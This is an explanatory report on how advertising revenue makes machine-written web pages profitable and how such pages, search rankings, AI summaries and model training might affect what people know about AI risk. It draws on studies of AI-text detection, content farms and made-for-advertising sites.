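# Advertising, machine-written web pages and public knowledge about AI risk

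## How could advertising affect what people know about AI risk?

Many websites depend on advertising for income. Companies pay to show ads on a page, and the site's owner keeps part of the money and earns more when more people visit. Until a few years ago, somebody had to spend hours writing the page first. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a readable article in seconds for almost nothing, and some site owners use them to publish in bulk. An obvious subject for such articles is AI itself, including the harm it might do.

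The worry about public knowledge rests on a chain of claims:

1. Advertising pays site owners for visits, whatever the quality of the page.
2. Cheap machine-written text attracts enough visits to be worth publishing.
3. Some of that text is about AI and its dangers.
4. The text reaches people. They read it on the site, or meet it through a search engine or an AI-written answer, or use a chatbot whose developer trained it on such pages.
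5. People end up knowing less about AI risk than they otherwise would.

Machine-written pages could reach people without leaving them less informed about AI risk. A page that correctly explains how a voice-cloning scam works may be the only explanation a reader ever sees, and that reader then knows more than before. The claim that these pages make people less informed therefore needs evidence beyond showing that people read them.

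Here, machine-written text means text that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. It excludes text that a person wrote and a model polished, though several studies count the two together. Public knowledge means what people accurately believe or can readily find out. It differs from worry, because a person can be very frightened of AI and know almost nothing about it.

### What happens to a page

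Someone could set up a site, have a language model write a few hundred articles for it, and publish one titled "Could AI escape human control?"

In programmatic advertising, software offers the ad space on a web page to possible buyers when a reader opens the page, and an automated auction decides whose ad fills it. Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* describes the buyer's side. The buyer first sets filters, such as language, region and time of day. For each page view that passes them, the buyer's system receives details such as the reader's location, an encrypted cookie identifier (a cookie is a small file that can keep track of visits) and, on some sites, the address of the page. It replies with a bid, and the whole process takes less than a second. A shoe company that wants to reach English speakers in Leeds may therefore pay for a space beside an article on runaway AI,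 although nobody at the company chose the site or read it. Buyers are bidding for the reader's attention, and the article's accuracy affects their bids only if they make the effort to consider it.

The owner also needs readers, and many of those come from search engines. Google's guide for site owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, a program follows links from pages already on its list and downloads what it finds, so a link from the site's front page may be enough for it to find the new article. In indexing, Google's software analyses the text and stores the result in a database. In serving, the software responds to a query such as "can AI escape" by picking out matching pages and ordering them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's language and location. Google doesn't promise to index any page and doesn't accept payment for a higher rank,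 but owners can tailor their pages to rank better, a practice called search engine optimisation.

When Google indexes pages, it also groups those with similar content and chooses one to represent the group, which should keep plain copies out of the results. But a language model can reword one article a hundred times at almost no cost, and Google will group those versions together only if its software rates them as similar enough.

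Some readers get a web page's claims through an AI answer engine, a chatbot or search feature that retrieves pages, writes an answer from them and cites them. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of US adults said in February 2026 that they ever read such summaries at the top of search results. Someone who reads only the summary takes in the page's claims without visiting it, and the page's owner earns nothing from that reader.

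Training works on a slower timescale. The developer of a language model collects text from across the internet, cleans it, removes duplicates, and then has the model guess the next word in many passages. After "the engineers switched the system", a model might guess "on" or "off". When the guess is poor, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections inside the model so that the right word is more likely next time. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the public web is the largest source of text for pre-training, and that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited.

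The article about AI escaping control would be one page among billions and might have no effect on a model trained on it. A thousand pages repeating the same false claim, such as which company's system caused an accident, could make a model more likely to repeat it. Developers filter their data and train the model further, so a bad page in the training data does not necessarily lead to a bad answer.

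### Telling machine-written text from human text

Web pages rarely carry a reliable record of who or what wrote them, so researchers who want to count machine-written pages use AI-text detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether a model produced it. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, explain that these detectors rely on statistical patterns in word choice and sentence structure. Frequent use of "delve" is a crude example. They add that detectors sometimes flag human writing as machine-written and sometimes miss machine-written text.

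Sensitivity and specificity measure those errors. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly passes. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, a detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. If its specificity is 98%, it also flags 18 of the 900 human pages. The raw count of 108 is close to the true number, although one in six flagged pages is a false alarm. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000 pages, the same detector catches 9 and wrongly flags about 20, so the raw count is nearly three times the true number.

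Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 108 pages flagged in 1,000, this gives (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10, the correct share. Visokay and colleagues use a similar but much more elaborate correction, because error rates vary with the language, the length of the text and the kind of site. No correction lets a detector show whether a page is true, since people write many false pages without a model's help and a model can write an accurate one.

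### What counts as AI risk

AI risk means the possible harms of AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts into three kinds. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by writing malicious code or seeking help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from a chatbot's misleading advice to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks come from widespread use. For example, people may lose jobs or rely on AI so heavily that their critical thinking weakens.

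The evidence for these harms is uneven. According to the same experts, harms from AI-generated media now have strong empirical support, while the evidence for dangers that depend on future abilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly places misuse and crime, damage to the information people rely on, and risks to critical systems among the harms that already show up more clearly in actual incidents. A writer who presents a documented harm and a theoretical one with the same confidence misleads the reader about at least one of them, even if each sentence is defensible on its own.

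### Why poor text might do more damage here

Readers have trouble testing claims about advanced AI because a few companies often hold the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If assessors who had seen the documents were unsure, members of the public have little hope of settling the question from a web page.

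Facts about AI capabilities also go out of date quickly. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. In mid-January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. By early March a newer model had a horizon of roughly twelve hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts from January already felt much too conservative. An article that gave the January figure was out of date within two months and may remain in search results for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

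People who follow the field closely also disagree. Economists differ over whether new jobs will make up for those that AI removes. Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from METR's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the Anthropic assessment to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, might be less than a year away. Twelve days later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that extrapolations from METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real research. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the extrapolated horizon at 33 times the one OpenAI reports from its own internal work. Someone who reads only one of these essays gets a lopsided picture, even though its writer is sincere.

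This problem is easy to overstate. Medicine and finance are also full of claims that lay readers cannot check, and experts disagree in those fields too. AI risk even has an advantage over subjects whose best work is behind a paywall, because METR's assessments and the international report are free to read online. Readers who know about them can read them instead of the retellings.

### Three ways knowledge can get worse

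Advertising could have the obvious effect of increasing the number of false statements about AI risk. For example, a page might claim that a model copied itself out of a laboratory when nothing like that happened, and some readers would believe it. Researchers can measure this by checking claims against the original documents.

Knowledge can also narrow as more pages repeat the same few sources. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) retells an *MIT Technology Review* article about METR's November measurements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) retells the same article, and the site dated both pages 1:15 p.m. on 20 November. Both credit the magazine, and neither shows whether a person or a model wrote it. A searcher who finds all three pages has found only one piece of reporting. Both retellings give a doubling time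 of four months for task length on METR's original plot, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about seven. Each figure may be defensible, since the doubling time depends on which years are used to fit the trend. But a reader who sees "four months" twice may well take the second page as confirmation of the first.

Finally, good sources can become harder to find even when the sources themselves don't change. If twenty pages with little content rank above METR's own in search results, people won't necessarily believe anything false, but less good information will be easy to find. That is still a loss of public knowledge, which includes what people can readily find out. A survey of beliefs could miss this loss entirely, but it would show up in search rankings or in how long people take to reach an original document.

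### Which links have direct evidence

Direct evidence supports much of the chain for machine-written text in general. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has identified 3,006 AI content farms, sites that publish cheap machine-written text in bulk, and it counts 300 to 500 new ones a month. NewsGuard reports that many of them get their revenue from programmatic advertising. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* describes many of them as made-for-advertising sites, whose main purpose is to show ads, and notes that advertisers fund them unknowingly. The same article links 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian influence operation, so money is not the only motive.

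Such pages do appear in search results. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that 13.6% of the sites that Bing's results linked to in 2025 were mostly machine-written, and describes this as a lower bound. The figure doesn't measure how many people visited those sites, and it covers all subjects, not just AI risk.

There is less evidence about machine-written text on AI. The closest measurement by topic is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which detected AI use in 16.1% of science and technology articles, compared with 9.1% of all articles. It also found invented claims far more often in the articles that its detector flagged as machine-written. These findings make it plausible that machine-written articles about AI risk are common and often wrong, but they don't measure either, because science and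 technology is a much wider category than AI risk and local newspapers are not content farms.

Advertising could affect what people know about AI risk through the training of AI models. There is evidence that developers train models on web text and that a substantial share of web pages now contains machine-written or machine-edited text. The claim that this makes a model's account of AI risk worse is an inference.

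Inferring what people know about AI risk from what they are exposed to also relies on evidence from other subjects, mainly political and health disinformation. The Carter Center and The McCain Institute's *The Disinformation Economy* (2024) estimated that 81% of traffic to known disinformation sources went to sites with direct access to programmatic advertising. It also found that disinformation publishers were not a core part of the ad systems' business, and that only 35% of those systems had one as a direct client. These figures track advertising money and don't show how many visitors believed what they read, or whether visitors to a page about AI would be more or less credulous.

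## Why does advertising pay for machine-written pages?

A page makes a profit when its ads bring in more than the page cost to produce. Page revenue is what a site earns in advertising per thousand page views, so the sum is:

profit per page = views × page revenue ÷ 1,000 − cost of the page

If a page earns $5 per thousand views, each view earns half a cent. An article that a writer charged $100 for then needs 20,000 views to break even, while one that a language model produced for 1.5 cents needs three.

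These figures are illustrative, but measured costs and prices are fairly close to them. The measurements come from machine-written sites in general, and none of the studies below reports separately on pages about AI risk. Ad auctions work the same way on those pages, so the same calculation should apply, but nobody has shown how much those pages earn.

### What a page costs and what it earns

Developers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. An article of 1,100 words is roughly 1,500 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it costs 1.5 cents to generate.

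Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced machine-written text on a larger scale. To make training examples for other models, they had one model write short conversations with two alternative endings and a second model vote 32 times on which ending was better. At commercial per-token rates, each finished example cost about 1 cent, or about 2 cents if it was built around a summary. They put the price of a comparable example from human workers at $1.30 or more. Their writing model was small, and training examples are not web articles. A publisher who has a leading model search the web before writing will pay more, but a page that costs 50 cents still breaks even at 100 views.

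Page revenue depends on how many ads a page sells, the price of each, and the share of that price that reaches the site. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, publishes averages from the auction records of some of its members. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for July to September 2025 gives an average price of $4.27 per thousand ads on websites and mobile apps, of which sellers kept 73.2%, or $3.13. At that rate, a page has to sell about 1.6 ads per view to reach a page revenue of $5 per thousand views.

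Only 21 advertisers supplied data for that quarter. A little-known site probably gets less for each ad, but it can respond by showing more. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) gives higher prices for the second quarter of 2026, from $6.55 to $7.90. But 41.6% of that quarter's spending went to ads on internet-connected televisions, and these cost several times as much as ads on web pages.

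Building the site also costs money. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, paid a freelancer $365.63 for a news site that ran on ChatGPT and plagiarised other outlets. At half a cent a view, the owner of such a site needs about 73,000 views to recover the money. The set-up cost adds $3.66 to each page if the site has 100 pages, far more than the writing costs, but less than 4 cents if it has 10,000. When the writing is almost free, an owner therefore has good reason to publish in bulk.

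### Why many narrow pages beat a few good ones

When a publisher had to pay a writer $100 for an article, the subject needed 20,000 interested readers for the article to break even. If 50 people a year search for whether a cloned voice could get past one particular bank's telephone security, and all of them open a page about it, the page's ads bring in 25 cents. A publisher who paid a writer would lose $99.75, while one who used a model would make 23.5 cents. That is too little to justify making one page, but 100,000 such pages would make $23,500.

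The publisher also does not have to guess which subjects will attract readers. If 100 pages cost $1.50 in total and 99 of them get no visits, the remaining page recovers the full cost with 300 views. A publisher who pays for human writing has to choose subjects carefully because each page that fails to attract readers costs $100.

The number of readers limits this strategy. A hundred reworded versions of one article mostly compete for the same searches, and publishing more of them doesn't make more people curious. Publishers therefore profit more by covering many small subjects, with enough variants of each to catch differently worded searches.

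Suppose the publisher could pay a specialist $50 to check an article's accuracy. At half a cent a view, the check would pay for itself only if it brought in 10,000 extra views. People scanning search results can't see which articles a specialist has checked, so those views would have to come from returning readers, links from other sites, or a better search ranking. A newspaper with subscribers might gain views in all three ways, but a site that relies on one-time visitors has much less chance of doing so.

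Now suppose that nobody checks the article, it is wrong, and 10,000 people read it. The publisher earns $50, the same as from an accurate article with as many views. If each reader wastes five minutes, together they lose more than 800 hours, which don't appear in the publisher's accounts. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The publisher may later bear some of the harm through a lawsuit or a lost place in search results, but a publisher with many cheap sites can afford to lose one.

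The same calculation also makes it profitable to publish accurate pages that no one would otherwise have written. The 404 Media reporter described the automated site's articles as short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate. A correct answer to a question that 50 people ask each year helps those people, but the calculation gives a publisher little reason to prefer it to a wrong answer.

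### Why advertisers don't pay less for poor pages

Advertisers could change the result by bidding less for space on bad pages. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an advertising-industry body that fights fraud, worked with the ANA and the technology company Fiducia to test whether they do. TAG (2026) estimated that between 1.3% and 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web went to AI slop, its term for low-value, mass-produced AI content made mainly to earn ad revenue.

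By the industry's usual measures, the slop was slightly better than the clean pages. TAG found that 77.2% of ads on slop were viewable, against 74.9% on clean pages, and that invalid traffic, such as visits by bots, was 0.05% against 0.32%. Advertisers also paid more for slop, at $7.08 per thousand ads against $6.15 on clean pages, after adjusting for ads that failed the quality checks.

These measures show whether a person had a chance to see an ad. A site owner can score well with a simple page, large ads and real visitors, whatever is in the article. An advertiser who wants to know more would have to look at the page, and few could look at every page that carries their ads. According to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the better-performing group of advertisers in early 2026 bought space on 32,998 sites and apps, and the worse-performing group on 67,049. Many advertisers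 use lists of sites to avoid, but someone has to identify a site before it can be listed.

### From content farms to made-for-advertising sites

Bulk publishing for ad money is older than language models. Around 2010, content farms such as Demand Media paid freelancers small fees to write large numbers of how-to articles on subjects picked from search data. They had to choose popular subjects to cover the fees. By the formula, an article with a $15 fee and page revenue of $5 per thousand views needs 3,000 views to break even. Google changed its ranking system in 2011 to push such sites down.

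Owners of made-for-advertising sites often pay to attract the visitors who will see the ads. In 2023 the ANA studied $123 million that 21 marketers spent on 35.5 billion open-web ads. About 15% of the spending went to made-for-advertising sites. Only 36 cents of each dollar that entered the buying systems effectively reached a consumer.

The often-quoted figure of about $13 billion a year is based on that share. If $13 billion is 15% of the market, the whole market is nearly $90 billion, about 700 times the size of the sample. The 21 marketers volunteered and may not have been typical, so the $13 billion figure is a rough guess.

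The share then fell sharply among the advertisers the ANA follows. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported a median of 0.8% in 2025, although some advertisers still spent up to 28.7% of their money on such sites. ANA (2026) reported that the share rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after staying between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025, and named AI slop as an emerging subtype.

Those results are hard to reconcile with TAG's analysis of the same quarter. If slop is a kind of made-for-advertising content, it can't receive 1.3% to 2.4% of spending when all made-for-advertising sites receive 1.1%. Either the existing lists of made-for-advertising sites miss much of the slop, or TAG's definition includes sites that are not made for advertising in the older sense. If the lists miss much of the slop, a failure to recognise newer sites would explain part of the decline since 2023.

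The advertisers who share their data are likely to be the ones who watch their spending most closely, so a fall among them is weak evidence of a fall among the small businesses that buy ads through the same auctions.

### Paying for visitors

A site that buys its visitors has another cost to cover:

profit per visit = pages viewed × page revenue ÷ 1,000 − price of the visit

If a site's owner pays 3 cents for each click that brings in a visitor and earns $5 per thousand page views, the owner loses 2.5 cents on a visitor who reads one page and makes 7 cents on a visitor who clicks through 20. This explains why so many made-for-advertising sites split an article into a slide show.

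AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs, is an unusually well-documented example. Its operators left their instructions to the language model exposed in the sites' code, and Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), fraud researchers at the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify, published them in *DV Exclusive*. The operators told the model to turn any title it received into a "listicle" with one short paragraph per slide. The first five to ten slides had to contain the most shocking points, "anything that stops someone mid-scroll", and each paragraph had to arouse an emotion such as fear or anger. The examples in the instructions concern symptoms such as odd-looking moles.

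Some articles ran to 56 slides with up to eight ad banners on each, and the ads changed every few seconds. The operators paid about 4 cents per slide for an AI-generated picture, so an article cost them up to $2.24. If they had sold every banner at the ANA's average price, a visitor who looked at ten slides would have brought in about 25 cents, and nine such visitors would have covered the article's cost. A real site sells fewer ads and for less money, though the changing banners make up some of the difference.

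Nagornov and colleagues describe all revenue above the production cost as pure margin, which leaves out hosting and, for sites that buy their visitors, the cost of those visits, which may be the largest expense. They report tens of millions of ads shown across the network. At $3.13 per thousand, 30 million ads would earn about $94,000 before those expenses.

Other schemes seem to be of a similar size. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that attract people with ads for AI companions and send them to machine-written pages full of ads from real brands. Together these networks drew more than 2 million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimated that one network could take in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That might be enough to support a few people using a language model, though not a newsroom.

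Another way to get visitors is to take over an address that people and search engines already know. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), many of AutoBait's domains once held legitimate material, but their owners let the registration lapse. One had belonged to a financial blogger who died.

### What DeGenTWeb measured

These cases show that the business exists. To find out how common such sites are, and whether money is the reason they exist, researchers need a broad sample of the web and a reliable way to classify the sites in it. The computer scientists He and Govindan, of the University of Southern California, built a system for this, DeGenTWeb, which looks for sites whose articles and other explanatory text are mostly machine-written.

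Judging a single page is unreliable, so the system judges a site from 15 of its pages. It removes menus and repeated text, and it rejects pages that are not in English, are too short, consist mostly of lists or fragments, or largely duplicate other pages on the site. Binoculars, an open-source AI-text detector, then scores each remaining page, with lower scores for text that is more likely to be machine-written. A simple classifier uses the nine values that divide these scores into tenths to classify the site as machine-written or not.

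To set and test that line, He and Govindan needed sites whose origin they knew. For human writing, they took 10,000 sites from an October 2014 archive, years before ChatGPT was released. For machine writing, they took 1,172 sites from the same archive and replaced the main text of each page with text from one of eight language models, keeping the layout. They also made 84 complete sites with two commercial AI site builders, Wix and B12. In 30 trials, they trained the classifier on half of the archived and rewritten sites and tested it on the rest.

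The system wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites. It missed 1.5% of the sites with replaced text, 2.2% of the Wix sites and 2.6% of the B12 sites. In at least nine trials out of ten, the error rates were no higher than these. Specificity was therefore about 99.9% and sensitivity about 98%. When the system used one page per site instead of 15, it missed 15.2%. It flagged only about 0.6% of 328 sites whose human text a model had polished. One of its few false alarms was a site that hosts the Bible, a text so common in language models' training data that the detector classifies it as machine-written.

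He and Govindan then applied the system to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They dated each site by its oldest archived page in the sample. Over the whole period from January 2020 to July 2026, 7.3% of sites were mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites from the second half of 2022 to 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% among those from January to July 2026.

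Machine-written sites probably did not become less common after early 2025. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 new sites with Wix, which had just overhauled its site builder, and their system detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by several models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The usual correction for the error rates above would raise the estimated share only from 20.9% to about 21.2%, but those rates don't hold for the newest models, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. A commercial detector, Pangram, did detect the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

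These percentages also apply to much less than the whole web. He and Govindan drew almost 1.3 million sites from the archive, and only about 9% had 15 suitable pages. Their results describe English-language sites with a good deal of prose, which is the right group for a question about public knowledge.

Older sites have changed too. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14.0% had shifted markedly towards machine-like text. When He and Govindan shuffled the dates of the pages at random, only about 1% of sites showed that shift.

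### What people find through Bing

An archive contains many sites that hardly anyone visits. To get closer to what people see, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow between February and August 2025. Across all the searches, the top 20 results led to 18,169 sites that the system could judge, and the 13.6% mentioned earlier is based on these sites. At least one of the first ten results was on a mostly machine-written site in 43.8% of the searches, and at least one of the first 20 was in 63.5%.

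Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. An owner who spends almost nothing on writing can therefore reach searchers nearly as well as one who spends a lot, at least for how-to questions. The experiment didn't test searches about the dangers of AI.

About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results, 1,669 sites, used old addresses that had at least one archived page from before 2023. About a fifth of these had previously been almost empty. Another 13.7% had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022 and then became active again. One of the revived addresses, CGS.org, had belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in the 1990s and later carried blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos.

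The sites also published faster after they switched to machine-written pages, as the formula would predict. For a typical machine-written site that had been active before ChatGPT, the archive added new pages at 2.3 times the earlier rate. For a typical site that was not machine-written, the rate fell to 0.7 times its earlier level.

### Signs of a financial motive

He and Govindan next looked for ways the sites might make money. They checked up to three live pages on each of 10,070 machine-written sites and 13,851 others for ads, affiliate links (which pay the site when a reader buys something) and the software behind the site. They also used a language model to sort the sites by purpose.

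| Feature | Mostly machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear financial incentive (Common Crawl sample) | 79.6% | 59.9% |
| Google AdSense, an ad service open to small sites | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ad services for established publishers, or that seek higher bids | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and similar tools for keeping an audience | 2.3% | 7.1% |

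The last two rows are the most informative about readers. A publisher who wants subscriptions, donations or newsletter readers needs people to come back, and readers who feel cheated won't. The machine-written sites used these methods about a third as often as the others, and the gap appeared in every category of site. They seem to make their money from single visits, where accuracy has the least weight in the formula.

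Some owners run many sites. AdSense gives each payee an identifying number, so sites that share a number have the same payee. The largest group that He and Govindan found had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its posts to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The text would have cost about $4,400 at 1.5 cents a post. At $100 a post it would have cost $29 million, and it is hard to imagine anyone spending that much on such narrow subjects.

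### The industry's own counts

Two companies track these sites continuously. One of them, NewsGuard, counted 3,006 AI content farms as of March 2026. In 2023, it found 393 ads from 141 brands on 55 such sites. Well-known companies were therefore already helping to fund machine-written sites, although 55 sites are too few to show how much money was involved.

DoubleVerify counts ad requests from pages it classes as AI slop. It counted 184 million in January 2026 and 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, and traffic to them had quadrupled.

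NewsGuard and DoubleVerify both sell advertisers protection against such sites, so they benefit from reporting large and growing numbers. Their numbers may still be right, but a company that gets better at finding slop will report more of it even if the amount stays the same, and outsiders can't easily separate this from real growth. Research by He and Govindan, who have no such product to sell, does support the direction of the trend, as it found a steep rise up to 2025.

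Estimates of how much advertisers spend on machine-written pages differ more than twentyfold. If all 834 million requests in September had led to a sale at $4.27 per thousand, advertisers would have spent about $3.6 million that month, or $43 million over a year. TAG's estimate of 1.3% to 2.4%, applied to a market of nearly $90 billion, gives between $1 billion and $2 billion. DoubleVerify sees only part of the market, and the two organisations may define slop differently, but the gap is still too large to put much confidence in either total.

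### Brown Brothers Media

The best-known case of 2026 was Brown Brothers Media, a company owned by the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, which published cheap text at web addresses that readers already trusted. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site *Futurism*, describes how the company bought established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with many thousands of machine-written articles a month. Former insiders said the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists the many sites that *Futurism* linked to the network.

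In 2025 the company said that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't check. If it was true and the sites earned $5 per thousand views, the network took in about $250,000 a month. That would pay for 2,500 articles at $100 each, before other costs such as buying the sites. *Futurism* counted many thousands of articles a month, so at those rates the company could not have paid people to write them all. AV Club's *Read This*, which summarises the investigation, mentions writers in Southeast Asia, so people still did some of the work.

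The purchases gave the company a reputation that would have taken years to build. One was *Space Daily*, a widely read space news site. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the company put the name of a nonexistent NASA engineer on its articles. A reader who tried to judge such an article by its source would have found a familiar publication and an apparently qualified author. This matters for AI risk, as for any technical subject in which readers depend on expertise they can't test.

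Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), a follow-up article, reports that the network's sites, including the technology site *Silicon Canals*, often held the very top places in the personalised section of Google News, with many slight variations on the same story. When the reporters first approached Google, it gave a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That appeared to change after they published the investigation on 17 September. By 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

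The halt shows how vulnerable this kind of business is. Its articles cost almost nothing to replace, but it depended on one company for most of its readers. A publisher with paying subscribers could have survived for a while after losing its place in Google News.

### How much does advertising explain?

The evidence so far shows that ads can pay for machine-written pages and that some people make a business of it. Advertising may still not be the reason for most of these pages, and He and Govindan's own data give several reasons to doubt that it is.

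In their study, a "clear financial incentive" includes selling something. Of the 10,070 machine-written sites they examined, 3,578 belonged to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics, 1,429 were online shops and 343 sold software. Together these make up 53%. Sites that publish articles or depend on affiliate links make up 39%.

If one in a thousand visitors to a plumber's website hires the plumber for a job that brings in $200 of profit, a thousand views are worth $200 instead of the $5 they would earn from ads. The website therefore doesn't need to carry ads. A shop or a clinic also has a reputation to protect, which gives it some reason to check what it publishes, but only where customers would hold a mistake against it.

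The gap between 79.6% and 59.9% is also weaker evidence of a profit motive than it looks. Only about 2% of the machine-written sites were personal pages or belonged to organisations such as clubs, compared with 20% of the others. That difference alone could account for most of the gap. People who write for pleasure or for a cause may prefer to do their own writing, in which case the gap reflects their avoidance of language models more than what attracts others to them.

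The researchers found no ads or affiliate links on 1,506 machine-written editorial sites, about 15% of all the machine-written sites they examined. Some look like hobbies, with advice on birds or gemstones. Some may be new projects whose owners plan to add ads later, and some may show ads only after a visitor accepts cookies. Others earn money in ways visitors don't see. One group of 32 nearly identical sites carried no ads, but all of them linked to sites in a Russian network called SAPE, whose customers pay for links that raise their own pages in search results. Because the links are meant for search engines, the business hardly depends on people reading those 32 sites.

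Flynn and Fischer say brands and publishers have a newer motive because they now compete to influence what chatbots recommend. A company that wants a chatbot to name its product can benefit from a page that no human opens.

In the Bing sample, however, machine-written sites and other sites were about equally likely to have a clear financial incentive. He and Govindan suggest that how-to searches may lead mainly to commercial sites of every kind, or that sites that make money may rank equally well however their owners produce the text. Under either explanation, people who search for practical advice mostly find pages meant to make money, only some of which are machine-written.

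The best test would be to cut off the ad money and see whether the pages stopped appearing. Something a little like this happened among the advertisers in the ANA's studies, whose share of spending on made-for-advertising sites fell from about 15% in 2023 to below 1% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the machine-written share of new sites in Common Crawl rose to 25.0%. If large advertisers' money had been sustaining these sites, their growth should have slowed.

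This comparison has a weakness, because the ANA's figures come from a few dozen companies and AdSense sells space to many smaller ones. The result is also less surprising because writing now costs less. A site that needs three views per page can survive a loss of ad income that would close a site that pays writers.

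## How much of the web is machine-written, and how does it differ from human writing?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Recent measurements are far lower, ranging from about 10% to 50%. They vary largely because some researchers counted every page now online, while others counted only new pages or new articles. The measurements cover all subjects, and none gives a separate figure for pages about AI risk.

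### How detector errors distort a count

Detectors can do much worse on real web pages than on test collections. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a test collection. They ran it on English pages from before 2022, when the web held almost no machine-written text, and it flagged 4.5% of them. On pages that combined English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector more than the writing did.

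Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully machine-written English texts in test collections that its developers had not used in training. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 95.5%, if 5% of pages are flagged, the correction formula from the first section gives an estimated machine-written share of (0.05 + 0.955 − 1) ÷ (0.725 + 0.955 − 1), or about 0.7%. Nearly nine in ten flagged pages would be false alarms.

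When machine-written pages are common, the detector undercounts them instead. If it flags 30% of pages, the true share is 37.5%, because the machine-written pages it misses outnumber the human-written pages it wrongly flags. At these error rates, the two mistakes cancel when the true share is about 14%. If the true share rises from below that level to above it, an uncorrected count is too high at first and too low later, so it makes growth look slower than it was.

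The accuracy of the correction depends on the error rates used in it. Pangram's developers had trained the free detector on texts from one of the collections that Visokay and colleagues used. Including that collection would have raised the measured sensitivity to 89.9% and cut the estimated share of machine-written pages by about a fifth.

Even a good estimate of how many pages in a sample of millions are machine-written is little help in judging any one of them. In October 2026, days after giving its award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it.

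### About a quarter of existing pages

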